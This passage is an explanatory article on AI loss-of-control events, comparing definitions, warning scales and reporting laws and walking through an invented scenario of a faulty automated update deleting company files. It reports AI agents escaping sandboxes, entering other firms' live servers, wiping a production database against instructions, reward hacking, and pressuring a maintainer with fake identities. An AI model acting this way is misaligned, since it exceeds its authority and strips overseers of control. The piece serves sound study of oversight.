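# AI loss-of-control events: what the term covers and how one could unfold inside a single organisation

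## Agents, oversight and the idea of a threat model

In an AI loss-of-control event, the people responsible for an AI system can no longer direct, correct or stop it. For instance, engineers might order a system to stop rewriting their company's software, and it might continue anyway. Definitions differ on how severe and lasting the loss must be. People have worried about this for decades, but it has become a practical concern for AI companies because their systems now do long tasks with little supervision, often inside the company that built them and before anyone outside has examined them.

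### Models and agents

An AI model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text, images or other data and produces an output. Billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, determine which output each input produces. During training, a computer sets the weights by running the model on a vast number of examples, measuring how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the gap. Language models first learn to continue text this way. Developers then train them further with rewards, numerical scores that are higher when the model answers well or completes a task. Developers choose the examples and the scores, but they cannot simply predict the model's behaviour by inspecting the weights, so they have to test it.

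An AI agent is a model with tools and a task. Software around the model gives it the task, carries out the action the model proposes (opening a file, running a program, sending a message), returns the result and prompts it for the next action. This cycle can repeat for hours or days. Agents can browse the internet, write and run code and work with other agents, according to the *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The important difference for oversight is that an agent's bad action may change something before a person has reviewed it, whereas a chatbot's bad answer has no effect until a person acts on it.

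How much an agent can change depends on its surroundings as well as on the model. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, separate an agent's affordances, meaning the resources and opportunities it has for affecting the world, from its permissions, meaning what it is allowed to do with them. An office temp with a master key can open every door, even if the manager has authorised only the post room. An agent in the same position can take an unsanctioned action, one that goes beyond its task or its authorisation. Stix and colleagues recommend the old security rule of least privilege, which is to grant only the permissions that the task needs.

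Developers also limit an agent's reach with a sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate a program from other systems and the internet. Sandboxes can fail. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that the company's models got past this isolation during internal security tests.

### From training to release

A new model passes through several stages before the public can use it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides the company's precautions into three stages: research, when models stay in sandboxes; internal deployment, when staff use the model under close monitoring; and external deployment. Testing continues throughout. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed sets of test tasks, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits, in which testers put the model under stress to try to make it behave badly.

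The stage that matters most here is internal deployment, which *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines as making a system available exclusively within the organisation that developed it. The system is no longer an experiment and does real work, but it tends to run with fewer restrictions than the public version. Companies often give researchers "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and an internal system may be able to read the company's private code, change experimental code, start training runs and call on other AI systems. According to Kwon and Casper, companies accept more risk in exchange for better performance because the users are employees rather than anonymous strangers.

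A developer may use a model internally for weeks before announcing it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic had an early version of Mythos Preview in internal use from 24 February 2026 and announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, criticises outside evaluations for mostly testing models through external interfaces before release, although the risks depend on how developers use and govern the models internally. A company's own tests can't rule out problems in advance either. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of one model revealed unwanted behaviour that earlier tests had missed, and that the company paused access.

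California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI all require developers to plan for and report on the risks of internal use, as Maheshwari and colleagues explain. But in January 2026 Kwon and Casper found no mechanism in either state law for independently verifying what a company reports. Company policies also have gaps. The risk process in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that the company has deployed externally, but it covers internal models only "in some cases", where the risk comes from a model circumventing oversight.

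Outside access widened in late 2026. In November OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it was starting to host assessors from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in a voluntary pilot. Two days later the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), whose list of gaps in regulation includes controls on internal deployment and statutory powers to get access to models. So a company can still have a powerful model at work internally before any outsider has checked it, though this is no longer true everywhere.

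### The four parts of oversight

Oversight consists of the people, rules and systems that observe an AI system and can intervene in what it does. For oversight to work, someone must be able to see what the system does, understand it, decide to intervene, and make the intervention take effect.

Suppose a small firm has an agent pay suppliers' invoices while a bookkeeper oversees it, and the agent starts paying twice whenever a supplier sends a reminder. If the bookkeeper's screen shows only the daily total, she cannot see the double payments. If it shows every payment, but each reminder carries a new reference number, she mistakes the two payments for two invoices. She might work out what is happening on the last day of the month, but let the agent run until Monday because forty suppliers are waiting and nobody left in the firm pays invoices by hand. Or she might press pause at once, and learn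 that the button holds back new invoices but does not recall the batch already sent to the bank. In each case, the firm still pays twice because one of the four parts of oversight fails (seeing what the agent does, understanding it, deciding to intervene, or being able to stop it), even though the other three are sound.

The standard description of this arrangement in safety engineering is the control loop. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, apply it to AI, using a method of accident analysis from safety-critical industries. A sensor monitors the process, and the controller, here a human, has a mental picture of how the process works. A decision rule turns that picture into a choice, which an actuator carries out. These four elements correspond closely to seeing, understanding, deciding and taking effect.

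Work on human oversight divides the subject differently. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) sets four conditions for the person in charge: causal power (the ability to make an intervention take effect), epistemic access (knowing what to do and when), self-control and fitting intentions. Epistemic access covers both seeing and understanding, while the last two conditions concern the decision. A person may fail to act because of tiredness or alcohol, the examples given in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), or may not be motivated to do the job properly.

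The decision deserves this extra attention because it can fail even when all the equipment works. Barrett and colleagues describe controllers who recognise that they should take a system offline but are unwilling to, because revenue or a critical service depends on it, or because they have staked their reputations on the project. They also describe controllers who cannot act as fast as the system does. They draw on the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's observation that controls weaken over time. After a long period without accidents, an organisation grows complacent and the controllers' understanding of a process falls out of date as the process changes, which can go unnoticed until an event exposes it.

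A sufficiently capable agent might distort the information that reaches its overseers or fail to carry out their commands. The bookkeeper does not face this problem, because the invoices cannot interfere with her screen or pause button, even if those are badly designed. With an agent, a single cause could damage several parts of oversight at once, so it is risky to count the four parts as independent layers of protection.

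### Threat models and forecasts

A threat model is a structured account of what could go wrong, through which steps, under which conditions and with what harm. The term comes from computer security, where the threat is usually a person. Some AI risks involve no clear adversary, so *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) prefers "risk modeling", though it notes that many people use the two terms interchangeably. For each risk, the paper names a hazard, an event and a consequence, then draws the causal path between them as a flowchart.

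The method that Barrett and colleagues adapt has four steps, and the invoice agent is simple enough to show them:

1. Name the loss to prevent and the hazardous state that could lead to it. Here the firm loses money, and the hazard is an agent that goes on making wrong payments.
2. Draw the control structure: who receives which information, and who can give which command.
3. Ask how each command could go wrong. The bookkeeper might never press pause, press it when there is no need, press it too late, or lift it too soon.
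4. Work back to the reasons, such as a screen that shows only totals.

A threat model might describe how one error can repeat for up to a month if the agent can pay without approval, the screen hides individual payments, and nobody reconciles the bank statement until the end of the month. A forecast would add a probability, such as a 2% chance that the firm loses more than £10,000 in this way next year. The threat model is useful without that number because it shows which condition to remove. Daily reconciliation would cut the month to a day, whether the original chance was 2% or 20%.

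Each condition added to a story can only make it less probable, but readers often mistake a threat model for a forecast, usually because a detailed story feels likely. If a path needs five independent conditions and each has a 50% chance of holding, the whole path has a chance of about 3%; if each has a 90% chance, the figure is 59%. A threat model does not include these probabilities, so it cannot show how likely the path is. The opposite mistake is to conclude that an outcome is improbable because one path to it is, when other paths may lead to it.

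Published work on loss of control consists largely of threat models, and many of them lack detail. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios that laid out a chain of causes in reasonable detail. Only 12 of those were concrete enough to estimate the economic damage. Stix and colleagues did not estimate how likely any particular scenario was.

Experiments can test parts of a path to loss of control. Because nobody can safely observe a real loss of control, *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) uses simulations. It has 20 scenarios, each in 20 variants that differ only in surface detail, for a total of 400 test cases. The researchers ran 13 models and recorded how often each one failed in each scenario. These failure rates are evidence about one step in the path, which is what a model does once it is in the situation.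 A forecast also needs an estimate of how often the situation would arise in a working company, which the failure rates don't measure.

### Misuse, faults and misaligned aims

Loss of control differs from misuse, in which a person directs an AI system towards harm. A criminal who uses an agent to commit fraud still controls the agent. Loss of control also differs from an ordinary software fault. When a payroll program crashes, staff restart it and correct the error, and they can switch it off at any time.

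Stix and colleagues distinguish two causes of a loss of control. The first is misalignment, a mismatch between what a system pursues and what its developers or users intend. For example, a scheduling agent asked for the earliest possible meeting might cancel three colleagues' appointments to make room. The second is pure malfunction, which involves no misaligned aim. The same agent might book every meeting an hour late because a technician set the wrong time zone. Stix and colleagues argue that pure malfunctions might still occur occasionally even if researchers solved the alignment problem completely, so an organisation would still need working oversight.

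Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the intended task. A help-desk agent whose score rises with every closed ticket can close tickets without answering them. This can happen because developers can only measure something close to what they want. In Barrett and colleagues' account, the controller believes that training has optimised the system for X, but the reward actually measured X′ and the tests could not distinguish the two. The difference appears only in conditions where X and X′ diverge. They add a second case, in which the reward was right but the system learned some other goal, Y, that happened to produce the same behaviour on every test. In both cases the overseers misunderstand the system before it starts work, so the second part of oversight has already failed.

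In practice, these categories overlap. An employee with the right access could turn an internal system towards harmful ends on purpose, which is misuse, or by accident with a badly written instruction, as Kwon and Casper note. The system might behave in much the same way in both cases. Misuse can also become loss of control if the person who started an agent cannot stop it, and so can a fault if it disables the off switch.

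Even a well-documented failure may be hard to classify. Stix and colleagues cite a coding system that wiped an entire production database, the live data a business runs on, after being explicitly told to change nothing. Regaining control was easy, and the outcome alone does not show whether the system was pursuing the wrong goal or had malfunctioned.

An AI system can also be aligned but not under control, though this case is less familiar. Barrett and colleagues include a scenario in which an AI system understands its designers' objectives better than its controller does, recognises that a command would create a hazard, and does not carry it out. The system has the intended aims and might even be right about the hazard, but the controller's command still has no effect.

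## What counts as a loss-of-control event

Whether the operators of the coding system that wiped a production database lost control of it depends on the definition used. Stix and colleagues use the case to compare two definitions developed through long consultations among governments, companies and researchers. The wipe plausibly counts as loss of control under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, because nobody could reliably direct the system. It does not count under the definition in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review by a large international group of experts, because the operators regained control easily. People may therefore agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether loss of control has ever happened, because they define the term differently.

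Older industries use "loss of control" in several senses, so they don't supply a ready-made definition for AI. Stix and colleagues found that in aviation it can mean that an aircraft has left its intended flight path or that a remote pilot can no longer command a drone. In the nuclear industry, it can mean a runaway chain reaction or a missing radioactive source.

### Six definitions compared

The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* describes loss of control as general-purpose AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". The 2026 edition changes the last condition to regaining control being "either extremely costly or impossible", and Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts that wording. The EU code describes the danger as people no longer being able to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down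 a model".

Three more definitions come from the United States. Somani and colleagues (2025), at the policy research organisation RAND, define loss of control as human oversight failing to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with "unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences". *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), published by the think tank the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), defines it as a system departing so far from its authorised limits that the operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse unwanted outcomes. The broadest definition is in a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It covers any of seven kinds of behaviour, including acting against instructions, operating beyond the intended scope and subverting a shutdown mechanism.

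| Definition | Which systems | What people lose | Way back | Harm required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report, 2025 | General-purpose AI | Control by anyone | No clear path | None stated |
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | General-purpose AI | Control by anyone | Extremely costly or impossible | None stated |
| EU code of practice | A general-purpose model | Reliable direction, modification or shutdown | May be easy | None stated |
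| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Any AI system | Obedience to instructions, rules or scope | May be easy | Only for unpredictable behaviour not otherwise listed |
| RAND | Autonomous, general-purpose AI | Adequate oversight | Not stated | Unintended, potentially catastrophic consequences |
| IST | AI systems (the study covers general-purpose ones) | Power to prevent, constrain or reverse outcomes | Operator cannot reverse the outcomes | Unwanted outcomes |

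None of the six definitions requires a system more intelligent than people; whether an event counts depends on evidence about what happened. Stix and colleagues cite several other authors who tie loss of control to superintelligence. Under that usage, nothing a present-day agent does could qualify, however much damage it caused.

Oversight and control can also fail separately. RAND's wording better fits a bookkeeper whose screen goes blank while her pause button still works, and the EU code's fits one whose screen works while the button does not. The distinction matters for what the *International AI Safety Report* calls passive loss of control, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight although no system has resisted them. (In active loss of control, the system's own behaviour undermines them.)

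The 2026 revision of the *International AI Safety Report* changes which cases qualify. The 2025 phrase "no clear path" depends on whether people know how to regain control, while the 2026 phrase "extremely costly" depends on what regaining it would take. Suppose engineers know that cutting power to a whole region would stop a system. The 2025 wording arguably excludes this case because a clear path exists, but the 2026 wording includes it. Now suppose that staff have no idea on Monday how to stop a system and find an easy fix on Wednesday. The 2025 wording arguably covers Monday and Tuesday, but the 2026 wording never applies. Stix and colleagues had noted that the earlier text left it unclear whether a difficult, expensive recovery counted. The revision settles that, though it gives no figure for "extremely".

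Researchers also disagree about whether loss of control is itself a harm. Barrett and colleagues attribute to Gomez (2025) the view that it is, whatever follows from it. The more common view is that it is a hazardous state that may or may not lead to harm. Gruetzemacher reads the 2026 definition as covering only catastrophic or existential risks, but the quoted wording contains no such limit, and Gruetzemacher grants that an irreversible loss need not end in extinction. If loss of control is a hazard, there is a reason to record it before anyone gets hurt.

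### Apollo Research's scale

Stix and colleagues abandoned a single boundary and proposed three degrees of loss of control. A *Deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain. *Bounded* loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain. *Strict* loss of control is as severe and permanent as an event can be, such as human extinction.

An event's place on the scale depends on its severity and persistence. Severity is how many people the event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which requires both preventing the system from doing more and halting the process it has already started. For the invoice agent, that means stopping new payments and recalling the batch at the bank. Persistence does not include how hard it is to repair the damage afterwards.

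The scale rests on the 12 concrete scenarios that survived from the 130 works reviewed. Four end in human extinction, two in engineered pandemics and two in the failure of critical infrastructure. The remaining four involve a war, a cybersecurity incident, economic disruption and human manipulation. Stix and colleagues estimated what each would cost and converted the cost to a score:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

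The divisor gives a loss of $550 trillion, the figure used for extinction, a score of 100. Each tenfold increase in the loss adds about 6.8 points.

The line between Deviation and Bounded loss of control is $1.4 billion, or 62 points. Stix and colleagues based it on the Strategic National Risk Assessment, a 2011 US government exercise that set out how large a loss must be to count as a national-level event. Its thresholds included $100 million for earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, and $1 billion for cyberattacks on data. Stix and colleagues used the $1 billion figure, adjusted for inflation. Using the $100 million figure, also adjusted, would put the line at about 55 points.

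The researchers acknowledge that the boundaries are meant to guide intuition, that cost is an imperfect measure of suffering, and that extinction may be over-represented because its cost is unusually easy to calculate. About half of the estimates came from existing studies of similar disasters and half from their own rough calculations. They left out the gradual disempowerment of humanity because its outcome is too uncertain for them to estimate a cost.

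A more serious limit is that the graph uses the same dollar figure for both severity and persistence, because there was no separate estimate for persistence. It therefore cannot show a low-cost event that nobody can stop, or an expensive one that ends in an hour, which are the cases where a second measure would help most.

The least costly of the 12 published scenarios costs $30 billion, more than 20 times the $1.4 billion threshold. All 12 describe disasters, and none is a Deviation, the category in which the incidents on record so far belong. The threshold is therefore of little use for judging real events in 2026, beyond showing that they were not national emergencies.

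### IST's warning levels

IST grades warning signs as well as damage. Its method comes from military intelligence, where analysts decide in advance which signs would precede an attack and then watch for them. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues call a sign worth watching for an *indicator*, and documented evidence of it an *indication*. They list seven indicators:

- scheming, or covertly pursuing other goals while appearing aligned
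- manipulation of people
- deception
- self-preservation
- unauthorised acquisition of resources, such as access to networks or data
- goal misgeneralisation, or competently pursuing a goal that passed for the right one in training
- drift in a model's behaviour over time

The levels then run from 0 to 5:

- **Level 0:** no indications anywhere.
- **Level 1:** indications only in research or controlled tests.
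- **Level 2:** isolated incidents in production, meaning live use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator.
- **Level 3:** several production incidents with a consistent pattern, two or more indicators together in one system, or signs that the behaviour is becoming more frequent or sophisticated.
- **Level 4:** widespread production incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm, or systems that can operate outside their intended limits and undermine safety mechanisms.
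- **Level 5:** compromised control mechanisms, corrections that no longer work and harm on a national scale.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (August 2026) applied the scale to three sets of incidents disclosed that summer. In the first, OpenAI models entered the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the second, Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to the live systems of three organisations during tests. In the third, an agent being tested by the UK's AISI tried to get malicious code accepted into an open-source project and used invented online identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused.

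IST put the incidents at Level 2 because they had reached production systems and all pointed to the same indicator, unauthorised acquisition of resources. Level 2 is well short of loss of control in IST's own sense, which its February report defines as a hypothetical state.

The Level 2 rating could be challenged as too high or too low. All the incidents began in tests, which suggests Level 1. IST rates them higher because of where the effects occurred, which seems reasonable, since the affected organisations had not agreed to take part in a test. But IST's own analysis suggests a level above 2. It found two indicators in the OpenAI case, and two indicators in one system is a criterion for Level 3. It found three in the AISI case, which meets one of the conditions for Level 4, although AISI reported no resulting harm and the incidents were not widespread. IST doesn't explain why it stopped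 at Level 2, so for now the descriptions of the incidents are more informative than the rating.

### What California and New York make companies report

Stix and colleagues write that California's SB 53 includes loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers must report. That is accurate but leaves out an important condition. The text of the law, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

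1. unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
3. loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
4. a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

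A frontier model here is one trained using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed type, such as a model evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count towards the $1 billion, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

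Loss of control without injury is therefore not reportable as such. Neither SB 53 nor New York's law defines the phrase, so a company would have to decide what it means and then whether the event caused an injury. Only the fourth kind of incident can be reportable before anyone suffers harm, and it has strict conditions, including that the model deceives its own developer. As worded, that condition excludes an agent that deceives an outside programmer, as in the AISI case.

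The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same four kinds of incident almost word for word. California gives developers 15 days from discovery to report an incident, while New York gives them 72 hours from when they determine that one has occurred or learn enough to reasonably believe so. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A developer that fails to report in New York faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, so it did not apply in the summer of 2026.

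A separate duty has a lower threshold and applies even if nobody has been harmed. Large developers must send each state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months by default. However, these summaries describe risks, and a company could file one without mentioning a particular incident.

Incident reports are also exempt from both states' public records laws. Outsiders will get only anonymised annual summaries, which California must produce from 2027 and New York from 2028, so the lack of a published report is not evidence that a company had no reportable incidents.

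### The European investigations

In Europe the immediate dispute is over whether the law covers tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that by mid-October 2026 the European Commission's AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the summer's incidents. The office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to a summary of that report in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used.

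Formal proceedings could follow in December, though the decision may slip into January, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Faisal (2026) in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*. They would be the first under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. A company in breach could be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies on 6 December.

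Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about the Act's reach, and that some argue its research exemption puts such tests outside it. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development on a model before a company places it on the market or puts it into service. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

The exemption looks plausible for the unreleased OpenAI model and the internal Anthropic research model involved in the incidents, but the argument is much weaker for any of the other models involved that were already on the market. It also seems likely to matter that a test that reaches another firm's live servers may have become a test in real-world conditions, even if nobody intended it to. A broad reading of the exemption would leave a gap where the risks of internal use are greatest, because the most capable models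 spend their first weeks or months unreleased.

The EU code treats loss of control as a systemic risk that developers must assess and reduce. A company could neglect that duty without an incident occurring, so the Commission may not have to show that a loss-of-control event took place. An incident could also occur even if the company had fulfilled its duty.

### One incident under each definition

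Suppose a company is testing an agent in a sandbox. On day 1 the agent leaves the sandbox, and on day 3 it enters another firm's servers and copies files that help with its task. The second firm's staff notice the intrusion on day 9. On day 13 the two firms revoke the agent's access and shut it down. Nobody is injured, the agent has not deceived its developer, and the clean-up costs $4 million.

| Definition or scale | Does it count? | Deciding condition |
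|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report, 2025 | No | Revoking access was a clear path back, although nobody took it until day 13 |
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | No | Regaining control was possible and not extremely costly |
| EU code of practice | Yes | For 13 days nobody could reliably direct the agent |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Yes | The agent operated beyond its intended scope |
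| RAND | Arguable | Oversight failed, but the consequences may not have been potentially catastrophic |
| IST's definition | Probably not | The operator did constrain the agent in the end |
| IST's levels | Level 2 or higher | The agent reached live systems |
| Stix and colleagues' scale | Deviation | The cost gives a score of about 45, below the line at 62 |
| California and New York | Not reportable | No injury, no catastrophic loss and no deception of the developer |

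Small changes to the story change how the event is classified. If the second firm is a hospital and the intrusion injures one patient by delaying their treatment, the event probably becomes reportable in California, and in New York once its Act is in force. It still falls far short of the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition. If the agent instead spreads to thousands of computers, and removing it means shutting down networks across several countries, the event meets the 2026 definition. The cost would probably also exceed $1.4 billion, which would make it Bounded loss of control.

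In a third, more troubling variation, the agent settles somewhere nobody can ever reach it and, for now, does nothing harmful. Both editions of the *International AI Safety Report* would count this as loss of control, because nobody can regain it. Under the two state laws, the company would have nothing to report unless the agent had deceived it along the way. The legal threshold depends on injury, while the scientific definitions depend on whether anyone can regain control. An event can meet either condition without the other, so the legal threshold is not simply a stricter version of the scientific one.

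### Broad and narrow terms

A broad definition produces false alarms. Stix and colleagues note that a model that cheats on a test arguably meets the EU code's definition, and the Hawley–Blumenthal list would cover almost any agent that ignores an instruction. If all such cases count as loss-of-control events, a minister or company director can no longer tell from the term whether an event is urgent. Stix and colleagues also worry that repeated false alarms will lead people to dismiss the whole subject as speculation.

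A narrow definition of a loss-of-control event leaves out incidents that could serve as warnings. In June 2026, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues wrote in *Signals in the Noise* that they could not validate their methods against real-world loss-of-control incidents because none had been confirmed. Yet the same paper describes a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business that was given a routine bug to fix, then deleted and rebuilt the live environment, causing a 13-hour outage. It also cites a monitoring project that had documented hundreds of cases of worrying behaviour.

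The count was also zero because an event had gone unnoticed. The earliest of the Anthropic incidents dates from April, but the company identified it only when it reviewed its test records after the Hugging Face disclosure in July, so it would have been missing from the count under any definition.

The harm a false alarm does depends on the response it triggers. Gruetzemacher wants a narrow definition because the responses under discussion include shutting down networks and power supplies, and doing that on a false alarm could cause more damage than the incident. When the only response is a report to a state office, a false alarm wastes a few hours. This favours a broad definition for recording and reporting events and a narrow one for emergency powers. California and New York have done nearly the opposite by setting a narrow threshold for reporting, the least disruptive response.

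The states' approach can be defended on the grounds that a duty to report every broken instruction would make the serious cases harder to find and might discourage companies from searching their own records. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six, or about one in 23,500, that had reached outside organisations' systems. A company that expected a penalty for each discovery might have searched less thoroughly.

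The threshold for a loss-of-control event could fall somewhere between a broken instruction and a bodily injury. One candidate is unauthorised access to systems outside the company, whether or not anyone suffers harm. That rule would cover all six of Anthropic's runs and the intrusion at Hugging Face, but not the model that cheats on a test. It would also exclude the wiped database and any loss of control that stayed inside the developer's own systems, so internal events would need a separate rule.

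## How an automated update could escape oversight inside one company

A loss of control confined to one company can begin with routine maintenance. In this invented scenario, a company of about 2,000 people uses an AI agent, called the operations agent, to run its internal systems. The agent gives staff access to files, restarts programs that have stopped, and clears out old data. Other AI agents write, test and release 400 updates to it a day. A person approves each update, but people no longer write any.

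The scenario has two versions. In the first, the cause is a malfunction, an ordinary mistake in an update. In the second, the cause is misalignment, meaning that the agent that writes the update pursues an aim its developers did not intend. The company is the same in both, so any difference in how well its precautions work comes from the cause.

### A broad permission and a flawed change

The company used to ask a person to confirm every deletion. Storage filled up faster than people could confirm deletions, so in March a manager gave the operations agent permission to delete any unused file on any internal system. From then on, nobody decided whether a particular deletion went ahead, so the company had lost that part of its oversight before anything went wrong. The manager could instead have allowed the agent only to move files to a holding area, with a separate program deleting them after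 90 days. That would have given people time to stop a deletion, but it would have required three months of extra storage.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Apollo Research's report on the governance of internal deployment, discusses AI systems with broad access and permissions inside the companies that build them, which may write code faster than people can review it.

In June the finance department asks for lower storage bills, and an author agent writes an update that changes what counts as "unused". Under the old rule, a file was unused if no person had opened it for 30 days and no program had read it for a year. The new rule drops the condition about programs, which looks redundant in the author agent's sample of files because people regularly open every file there that programs use. But elsewhere in the company, a program reads the payroll records once a quarter and no person ever opens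 them, so the new rule counts them as unused.

Oversight fails here because nobody fully understands what the update should and should not do. The finance department knows that it asked for lower bills, but nobody has written down which files the company must keep. A short list of actions forbidden to all updates would have helped, as would tests by someone other than the update's author. Even so, a company that makes 400 changes a day should expect some mistakes like this one, and it has three checks to catch them.

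### Three checks and one blind spot

Two reviewer agents examine the update. They run on the same underlying model as the author agent and work from the same sample of files. The author's tests pass, and both reviewers approve. The reviewers would have caught many other errors, but they miss this one because they share the assumption that produced it. The scenario assumes this overlap; how often real AI reviewers share an author's blind spots would have to be measured.

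A simpler check might have worked. Without having to interpret the word "unused", an ordinary program could compare how many files the agent would delete under the old rule and the new one, and block any update that more than doubled the number.

The update then reaches a human approver, with a summary that lists two approvals, a full set of passed tests and a forecast saving. She has 400 updates to review in an eight-hour day, or 72 seconds for each. She approves it, and oversight fails at this step because her decision has become a formality.

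To estimate how much these checks achieve together, suppose that one change in 1,000 is seriously flawed and that each of the three checks (two reviewers and the approver) misses 10% of serious flaws. The company makes 400 × 365 = 146,000 changes a year, so 146 of them would be seriously flawed.

If the checks are independent, meaning that a miss by one doesn't make a miss by the others more likely, the chance that all three miss a given flaw is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. On average, 0.146 flawed changes a year then get through, or about one every seven years. If all three checks miss the same 10% of flaws, the second and third catch nothing that the first missed, and about 15 flawed changes a year get through.

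The truth could lie in between. Let *s* be the share of serious flaws that no check can catch, and let each check miss a fraction *m* of the others, independently. Each check still misses 10% overall, so:

s + (1 − s)m = 0.1

flawed changes released per year = 146 × [s + (1 − s)m³]

| How the misses overlap | Flawed changes released per year | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap beyond chance (s = 0) | 0.15 | 7 years |
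| All three checks are blind to 2% of serious flaws (s = 0.02) | 3 | 4 months |
| All three checks miss the same 10% (s = 0.1) | 15 | 25 days |

A blind spot that covers only one serious flaw in 50 therefore raises the number released about twentyfold. The company could easily overlook this, because testing each check separately will show a miss rate of 10% in all three cases. The difference appears only when the company gives the same flawed changes to every check and counts how many pass them all. Adding a fourth reviewer with the same blind spot would remove none of the 15, while adding an independent one that missed 10% would cut them to about 1.5.

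These figures assume that the flaw rate stays constant, every check examines every change, the company makes changes every day of the year, and no correction introduces a new fault. The values of 1 in 1,000 and 10% are illustrative. Halving the flaw rate would halve every result, but the hundredfold gap between full independence and full overlap would remain. Most of the serious flaws would cause something less than a loss of control, such as an outage that staff repair the same morning.

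The approver stopped reading closely partly because seriously flawed updates rarely reach her. If the reviewers miss the same 10%, about one in 10,000 of the updates she receives is seriously flawed, and she sees one roughly every 25 days. Even when she approves an update without reading it, her decision is nearly always right. Better automated reviewers would make flawed updates even rarer and the habit of approving without reading harder to resist.

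The company could use a fixed rule to send the approver only the updates that affect deletion, permissions or shutdown. If there were ten of those a day, she would have 48 minutes for each. Reviewing all 400 properly, at 15 minutes each, would take 100 hours a day and require 13 people. A company of this size could probably afford that, but many updates would have to wait, and the company automated them to make them faster. Managers could also put a few known faults in the queue each week to check whether approvers still catch them.

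### Release, a misread warning and a late shutdown

A release agent installs the update in every department within 20 minutes, and the operations agent starts deleting files. Intervention is now much less effective, because withdrawing the update would prevent further deletions but would not restore any files. The usual precaution is a staged release, which tries the update in one department first, but the trial has to last long enough for the fault to appear. The payroll program reads its records once a quarter, so a one-day trial would have looked like a success. The holding area would have protected the company better, because it would have kept the files whether or not anyone noticed a problem during the trial.

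The next morning, an engineer sees that storage use has fallen by 30%, far more than the 8% forecast. The screen shows the fall in green because the company wants storage use to fall, so she mistakes a warning sign for good news. An alarm for any large departure from the forecast, in either direction, might have prompted somebody to ask why the update had cut storage use so much.

Two programs fail on the third day, and by mid-afternoon the engineers have traced the cause. One team owns the deletion rule and another owns the operations agent. The duty manager believes that only the technology director may switch the agent off, and the director is on a flight. The company also has reason to hesitate, because the agent restarts failed programs and gives people access to their files, and nobody has done either job by hand for a year. The company stops the agent five hours later.

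The decision fails here partly because authority is unclear and partly because of the dependence that Barrett and colleagues describe. A named person and a deputy, both authorised to stop the agent without asking anyone, would have solved the first problem, and regular practice at working without the agent would have reduced the second. The agent would have obeyed a stop command at any point in those five hours, so any loss of control is passive in the terms of the *International AI Safety Report*.

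### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

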